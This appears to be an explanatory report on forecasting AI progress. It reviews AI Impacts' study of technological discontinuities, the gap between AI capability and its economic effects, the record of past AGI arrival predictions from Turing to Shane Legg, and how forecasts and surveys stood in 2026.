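Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology, partly to find out how likely one is in AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years earlier it came than the previous rate of progress would predict. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year, and five years later somebody reaches 800. At the earlier rate, that would have taken 100 years, so the jump counts as 95 years.

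The researchers examined 38 trends, from the size of ships to the price of books. Twenty had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress, and 15 had one equal to more than a hundred. Many trends were so irregular that a jump was hard to tell from noise. When only clear breaks are counted, 12 trends, or 32%, had a jump of more than a century. Ten events caused all of these jumps, and the table lists six of them.

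| Year | Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
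| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The 1919 transatlantic flight brought a sudden jump in the speed of ocean crossings, although aircraft speed and range had both improved smoothly. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the Wright brothers' first aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed an ocean liner reached six years later, but could not fly far enough to cross an ocean. Aircraft got faster and flew further every year, and by the time their range reached the roughly 1,600 miles needed for a crossing, they were already around four times as fast as the best liner. Anybody following both speed and range could have predicted the jump. AI forecasters could do something similar by tracking abilities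 that are improving quickly but are not yet useful because another ability is missing.

These results also depend on what is measured and which past trend is assumed. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the faster-than-exponential trend that warships had been following.

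AI Impacts chose trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% is more like an upper limit than a base rate. Clear jumps of more than a century's progress occurred about once in every thousand years of a trend's history, which would give a trend a 2% chance of such a jump in any twenty-year period. The two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no jump as large as ten years' progress. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that many people remember as a breakthrough in image recognition, was only a few years ahead of its trend, though the data covered just two earlier years.

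These figures are less reassuring about AI than they look, because a fast trend needs a much larger jump to be counted. At the recent pace METR measured, even an overnight leap from 27-hour tasks to career-long ones would equal only about three and a half years of progress, too few for AI Impacts to record. The study shows that technologies seldom get a century ahead of their trend, but a lead of a few years could be enough for AI to have enormous effects.

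Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with lasting changes in growth rate. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a forecaster who sees a jump should reconsider the doubling time as well as the current level.

### Whether a surge in ability brings a surge in effects

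AI's abilities have risen much faster than its measured effect on the economy. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports census figures showing that 25.0% of American business establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to within six months. At that pace, the share would take almost eight years to reach 75%. But the current share is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier. If they beat their forecast by that much every time, the share would reach 75% in about four and a half years.

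AI use varies widely around the average. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, while growth in use has slowed among establishments with fewer than ten employees. A business counts as a user even if it uses AI very little. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. They judged its effect on national productivity to be small so far and attributed the recent improvement in productivity to causes that predate generative AI. Most of their analysis dates from June.

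In November, Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, looked at the economy again in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). He saw a small increase in productivity from AI but called the signs "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centers had raised American GDP by about 0.3%. That increase comes from spending on AI rather than from using it, and most of the equipment is imported.

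Layoffs have not surged either. Employers gave AI as the reason for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026, but for only 1,265 in October, according to figures Lichtenberg cites. These counts leave out jobs that companies never fill, and they include cuts that companies blame on AI for convenience.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect this kind of gap to last. They think AI is transformative and its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organizations limit the pace of its effects more than the technology does. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. They want researchers to ask how safe testing could become faster.

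They also doubt that ability has advanced as broadly as benchmark scores suggest, and describe a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. In their own tests, AI agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. METR found the same division between coding and judgment. If it persists, part of the delay in AI's effects comes from missing ability rather than slow organizations.

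Their argument about institutions is strongest where a process takes a fixed time or the law requires a human decision. It is weaker for work that a company can hand over to AI without asking anyone, as Anthropic did with new employees' questions. AI research is the most important example of such work.

Adoption could also be slow shortly before AI reaches a threshold. A business may get little from a system that completes 37% of a 100-step process and a great deal from one that completes 90%, even though the second makes only nine fewer mistakes in every thousand steps. Businesses also have to reorganize before they benefit. 冯 (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Furman divided firms into three groups in July. Some had become less productive because they were paying people to work out how to use AI. Most had not yet adopted it on any scale.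 Perhaps 10% had learned to use it and were gaining a lot. Economists call this pattern of early losses and later gains a J-curve.

If a tenth of firms, of average size, raised output per worker by 20% and the rest stayed the same, the national average would rise by 2%. A large jump at individual firms can therefore barely show in national figures until enough firms have made it. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that output per worker is climbing fast in a few industries that use AI heavily while their payrolls shrink, which resembles the early stage of this process.

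We would see the same evidence if AI were useful mainly in those industries and stayed that way. Low adoption, like weak AI systems in Drum's argument, is likely whether a threshold is near or far, so it barely changes the odds of either. Furman expected productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, a large change for an economy but far below the 10% some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Horses, too, took two decades to disappear after engines could replace them.

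Effects on jobs may also arrive in bursts because of when companies choose to lay people off. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found companies have historically saved layoffs due to automation for economic downturns. If they do so again, AI could improve for years with little visible effect on employment, and then many of the losses could come in a single recession.

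## How past arrival dates have turned out, and where forecasts stand now

Nobody has yet built an AI that can do all the mental work people do, so every arrival date that has passed was too early. This makes forecasters look more over-optimistic than anyone can prove, because the earliest dates can be checked first, while a forecast that is too late can't be proven wrong until AI arrives. MIRI quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who in 2009 considered a few thousand years a more reasonable estimate than several decades. He may turn out to be further off than the people who predicted 1980, but nobody can check that yet.

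### Dates from the founders of the field

The pioneers of AI based their forecasts mostly on their own judgement. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) notes that Alan Turing estimated in 1950 that computers would pass his test 30% of the time by 2000. In the test, a machine tries to seem human in a typed conversation.

Herbert Simon, who helped write some of the first AI programs and later won the Nobel prize in economics, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. His best-known forecast, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", was also wrong by decades. It is usually dated to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980.

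Simon's forecast is less extreme in context than it sounds. He was describing what would be technically possible, and he expected people to keep some jobs, a prediction that has held up much better than his date. These were the jobs in which people had the greatest comparative advantage, such as handling rough and irregular surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services.

I. J. Good kept revising his dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put its arrival between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed that an intelligence explosion would start in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970, his central estimate moved from about 1979 to about 1994, so the expected wait grew from 20 years to about 24.

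Some of the most embarrassing forecasts from this period may not be genuine. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains obvious mistakes, such as calling Turing "Ronald". But Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. Muehlhauser concludes that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that later writers have often exaggerated it.

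Less famous researchers did better in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those surveyed, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. No such computer existed when the 50 years ended in 2022, so the most common answer was right and nearly 60% of the answers were too early. But the most common answer had no upper limit, so it would have been right however much later AI arrived.

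### Dates from the hardware trend

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, based largely on the steady improvement of computers. A colleague had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying the same for the previous thirty years, so Vinge also named fixed years, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

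The thirty years ended in 2023, but the wider range has four years left. Vinge's target was also broader than AI. It included computer networks that "wake up", people linked so closely to computers that they count as superhuman, and biologically improved people. Having several possible routes should have made an early arrival more likely.

The hardware part of the forecast was sound. Vinge reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. By most estimates of the brain's computing power, computers reached that level within this range.

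In notes from 2003, reprinted in *Technological Singularity* (2013), Vinge still thought his dates reasonable but called software the strongest argument against them. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the best possible software improves only in proportion to the logarithm of hardware power. In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), the notes for a talk, he kept the same dates and judged hardware to be on track.

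His logarithmic law is less discouraging than he made it sound. If hardware grows exponentially, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so software would still improve steadily. Steady gains were enough for chess programs to beat the world champion. The law implies a long delay only if machine intelligence requires many more doublings of hardware.

Ray Kurzweil also extended exponential trends, with mixed results. His date for chess was almost exactly right, but his forecast for cheap computing was far too high. Armstrong and colleagues asked volunteers to assess the predictions in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The predictions were surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate. Armstrong and colleagues take that inaccuracy as a reason to doubt his later predictions.

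Kurzweil's main date for human-level AI is 2029, when he expects a computer to pass the Turing test. In 2002 he made a public bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, under rules that call for two-hour interviews. Passing this test is much harder than fooling somebody for a few minutes, but a machine could pass it and still be unable to learn a new job.

### Shane Legg's 2025 and 2028

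Shane Legg's forecast is unusual because he stated it as a probability distribution and has kept repeating it. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), a blog post written the year before he co-founded DeepMind, he said that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AI in 2025. When he worked out his beliefs more carefully, 2025 was still the most likely year, but the mean was 2028 because he gave some probability to the 2030s. He was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

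Legg thought computing power would soon stop being the obstacle. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10^18 operations a second by 2020. Japan's Fugaku, the fastest that year, reached a little under half that speed, and an American machine passed the mark in 2022.

The remaining problem was algorithms. Legg believed neuroscientists already had a good idea of how the brain learns from rewards, and that the cortex was the hard part. He guessed that within ten years researchers would have generative models powerful enough to do the cortex's job in an AI. He listed several candidates, including deep belief networks and liquid computation. None of them became the basis of today's systems, but large generative models such as GPT-3, which appeared in 2020, did.

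Carl Shulman, commenting on the post, objected to the narrow range. He argued that other people with similar knowledge of AI and neuroscience disagreed with Legg, and that to be 90% confident, Legg needed to explain why they were wrong. Legg replied that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, AI and the growth of computing together, and that those he had asked mostly agreed with him, though he admitted they were probably a biased sample.

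He was less certain in a 2011 interview, giving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. His median date had hardly changed since 2009, but he now gave a 10% chance of a date after 2050, whereas in 2009 he had given at most a 10% chance of a date after 2036.

At the end of 2011 he added a shorter-term forecast. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. By 2019 separate systems had learned each of these skills. In 2022 DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network that could caption pictures, chat and control a robot arm but could not process sound.

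Legg's forecast peaked in 2025, but it still made it slightly more likely than not that the year would end without human-level AI. He had described the forecast as a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long tail of late dates. If the curve starts in 2010, peaks in 2025 and averages 2028, it gives about a 7% chance of arrival in 2025 itself and about a 44% chance of arrival by the end of that year.

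In December 2025 Legg said on Google DeepMind's podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) that he still saw a 50% chance by 2028. Keeping the same date as years pass without AI means becoming more optimistic, though the presenter praised him for consistency. On the curve above, if AI has not arrived by the end of 2025, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2028 falls to about one in three, and the median moves to late 2030. Legg must have found the progress since 2009 better than he expected, or he was thinking of an easier target.

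The target is now more precise: Legg's "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Full AGI, which he expects three to six years later, would also match exceptional people, such as those who invent new physics or write great symphonies. To test for minimal AGI, he would first require the AI to reach typical human performance on every task in a collection of perhaps thousands. A team with full access to the system would then spend a month or more looking for any ordinary mental task at which it fails.

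A single failure is enough to fail this test, however well the system does elsewhere. In December 2025 Legg could easily name failures. AI systems were bad at learning new skills over a long period, as a person does in a new job. They also had trouble reasoning about pictures, such as judging which of two cars is bigger when one is further away.

### What collections of predictions show

Individual forecasts are easy to cherry-pick, so researchers have also studied them in bulk. Armstrong and Sotala found that people tended to predict AI would arrive 15 to 25 years from the time of the prediction. That would be a convenient distance, close enough to seem important and far enough that nobody will hold the forecaster to it. The predicted dates showed no sign of converging, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's.

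AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a corrected version of the data. The researchers took out duplicates, summaries of surveys, predictions that were not about general AI and repeated predictions by one person within ten years, and added some that were missing. This reduced the collection from 95 predictions to 65. The average date moved from 2040 to 2046, but the median stayed at 2030. (Grace (2016) also announced an error in the original paper, which is another reason to prefer the later analysis.)

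Survey results depend more on how researchers interpret predictions than on which ones they include. Armstrong and Sotala turned every statement into a median date, so "within about 100 years" could become a date 50 years away. AI Impacts instead recorded the first year by which the speaker thought AI was more likely than not to have arrived, which gives a median of 2037.

AI Impacts did not retest the original findings because many depended on judgement, such as whether a difference was visible. It found that predictions made before and after 2000 placed AI about equally far in the future. The median distance was 30 years, so fewer than half of the predictions can have fallen in the 15-to-25-year band when read this way. All six predictions from before 1980 were less than 30 years ahead, which would happen by chance only once in 64 times.

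Most of the predictions of when AI will arrive were made within twenty years of each other. That is too short a period to show whether the predicted date keeps moving back a year every year, always staying 30 years away. The data therefore don't support the common claim that this pattern proves AI forecasts are worthless.

AI Impacts also tested the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. If they did, older forecasters would predict shorter waits. The correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero.

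### Who publishes a date

People who expect AI soon have more reason to say so in public, because a date twenty years away is more newsworthy than one two centuries away. This selection effect can distort a collection of forecasts even if every forecaster is honest and unbiased.

Suppose 100 researchers expect AI in 20 years, 100 expect it in 40 and 100 expect it in 80. If 30 of those who expect it in 20 years publish their date, but only ten of those who say 40 and two of those who say 80 do, then 71% of the 42 published dates are 20 years away, although the median researcher expects to wait 40 years.

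AI Impacts tried to measure how dates that people volunteer in public differ from those that similar people give in surveys. In three of seven comparisons, the survey dates were later, by 7, 11 and 23 years. In another three, they fell within the range of the public statements, and in one they were two years earlier. AI Impacts puts the difference at roughly a decade, though the groups were only loosely matched.

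Choice of profession has a similar effect. Among predictions made since 2000, researchers who specialized in general AI gave a median date of 2033, compared with 2051 for other AI researchers. People who think general AI will soon be feasible are more likely to spend their careers on it, so their optimism may be a cause of their expertise as well as a result of it.

The predictions are also not fully independent. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of those in the original collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Members of such groups read each other's work and share arguments, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the arguments themselves.

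### Trends against expert judgement

Armstrong and colleagues examined five famous AI predictions and concluded that it is very hard to know in advance which forecasters to trust. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop greatly underestimated how long progress in AI would take, even though they were the leading experts, had thought carefully about the problem and would have seemed the most reliable source at the time. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher hostile to the field, correctly predicted many of its difficulties, but he went too far in suggesting in the 1960s that AI had nearly reached its limit.

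According to MIRI, expertise helps little in predicting when human-level AI will arrive because experts develop good judgement through frequent feedback on similar problems, as weather forecasters do. AI researchers have never seen human-level AI arrive, so they have had no practice at recognizing how far away it is.

Experts can forecast poorly even when the question is about a single skill with a clear trend. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, 43 participants estimated when a computer would beat the human champion. One gave the correct year, 1997. Thirteen gave years from 1992 to 1995, 28 gave years from 1998 to 2056, and one said never. Extending the trend in past ratings in a straight line would have been more accurate than nearly all of these estimates.

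This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that models outperform judgement, but a model also needs a trend that is likely to last. They suggest testing a trend by asking whether it would still have appeared if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law does fairly well on this test, since it is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped chipmakers in a market economy from improving chips. Robin Hanson's attempt to date the next economic revolution from the timing of the farming and industrial revolutions does worse, because a different climate or less coal in Europe could have moved those revolutions by centuries.

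### Forecasts a year or two ahead

Recent forecasters have made many predictions about the next year or two, which gives them the feedback that earlier forecasters lacked. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted on January 14, 2026 that the longest measured time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, and she raised her estimate in case the recent, faster pace continued.

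Claude Opus 4.6 came out about three weeks later with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, more than twice that of its predecessor. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. The 12-hour estimate was very imprecise, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. But METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once.

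So far Cotra's January forecast looks better than the correction. METR's November figure was up to 27 hours, close to the original median. The comparison is inexact because METR had by then moved to harder tasks, on which the same model may get a shorter horizon. Cotra had also warned that measuring such long tasks would become difficult. Still, Cotra, an experienced forecaster, quadrupled an estimate that was already nearly right after seeing one surprising model.

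The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, compared its numbers for 2025 with what happened. In February they judged that progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%. At that pace, a year in the scenario takes about 16 months, and the superintelligence it places at the end of 2027 would arrive around the end of 2028 if nothing else changed.

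The average hides large differences:

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June | October |
| METR's 80% time horizon | The scenario's published graph | 66% of the predicted pace |

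The last row shows that even precise predictions are hard to grade. The published graph contained an error. The time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall figure also depends on how they average. It would already have been 75% in February if they had weighted predictions equally instead of categories.

Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of people who followed AI closely. They expected the best model to score 88% on the same software test by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

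These errors are small compared with those of the 1960s, when forecasters were wrong by decades. But the recent forecasts were about benchmark scores and revenue a few months ahead, and nobody has yet shown that being good at predicting those makes someone good at predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

### What had arrived by 2025

The dates that pointed to 2025 deserve separate verdicts. For hardware, 2025 was a good estimate, at least for what a company could afford.

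The projected date was too early for broad human-level ability. Legg himself said in December 2025 that AI had not met his definition, and in November 2026 the best models still did badly on METR's tests of judgement.

For mathematics and coding, a forecast of 2025 was about a year too early. AI solved the last of the hardest FrontierMath problems in September 2026, and by November it usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have time horizons of years or even decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but far shorter horizons if the work had to be reliable.

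Kruel interviewed experts about when AI would be as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Their median date was 2035, and they gave a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2070. AI already largely matches people in two of the four subjects, nine years before the median date, so the forecast now looks about right or somewhat cautious.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Expectations swung during 2026. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* gives reasons for earlier dates, such as surging AI revenue, METR's graph and a mathematical breakthrough at OpenAI, but also discusses AI's continuing failure to run a business. Early in the year, the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He uses the term for the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its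 software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

The table lists several current forecasts with their definitions. The panel forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, published his forecast in November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and the researcher Ege Erdil gave his in a debate on Patel's podcast two weeks later.

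| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | An AI worth more to a company than all its human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Legg | An AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can | 50% by 2028 |
| Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research and development | A little under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | An AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
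| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Superforecasters | An AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median) |
| Expert panel | The same | 2050 (median) |

Redwood Research and Erdil need not disagree much, because a chance of a little under 30% by the end of 2028 is compatible with a median in the 2030s. The panel's dates assume that the milestone comes this century, and the medians would be later without that assumption.

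Large surveys of AI researchers show how much the wording of a question alone can change the forecast. Asterisk describes two, from 2016 and 2022, and Grace and colleagues ran a much bigger one in 2023, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Each survey asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The table gives the dates by which the combined answers implied a 50% chance of each.

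| Survey | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023, forecasts put 69 years between the date when machines would be better than people at every task and the date when they could do every occupation, even though occupations consist of tasks. People probably imagine different things when they read "task" and "occupation", and neither date can be a firm belief if changing one word moves it that far.

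The date for every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT had made language models famous. Researchers seem to have responded more to ChatGPT's popularity than to the previous six years of rapid progress in their own field.

Legg says that when he asks people about their dates, he often finds that he agrees with what they expect to happen but defines AGI differently. The dates for his own two definitions are three to six years apart. Differing definitions could therefore explain most of the gap between forecasts of 2027 and forecasts of the early 2030s.

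Different definitions cannot explain the gap between Patel's forecast and the panel's. Patel's target is harder, since matching the best experts in every field is a higher standard than beating nine professionals in ten. Definitions alone would therefore make his date later, but it is at least 17 years earlier. Patel and the panel disagree about how fast AI will improve at work that nobody can check automatically, and perhaps about how much to infer from the latest results. Earlier in the year, Patel had said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics, and much of that advance came after the panel answered in April and May.
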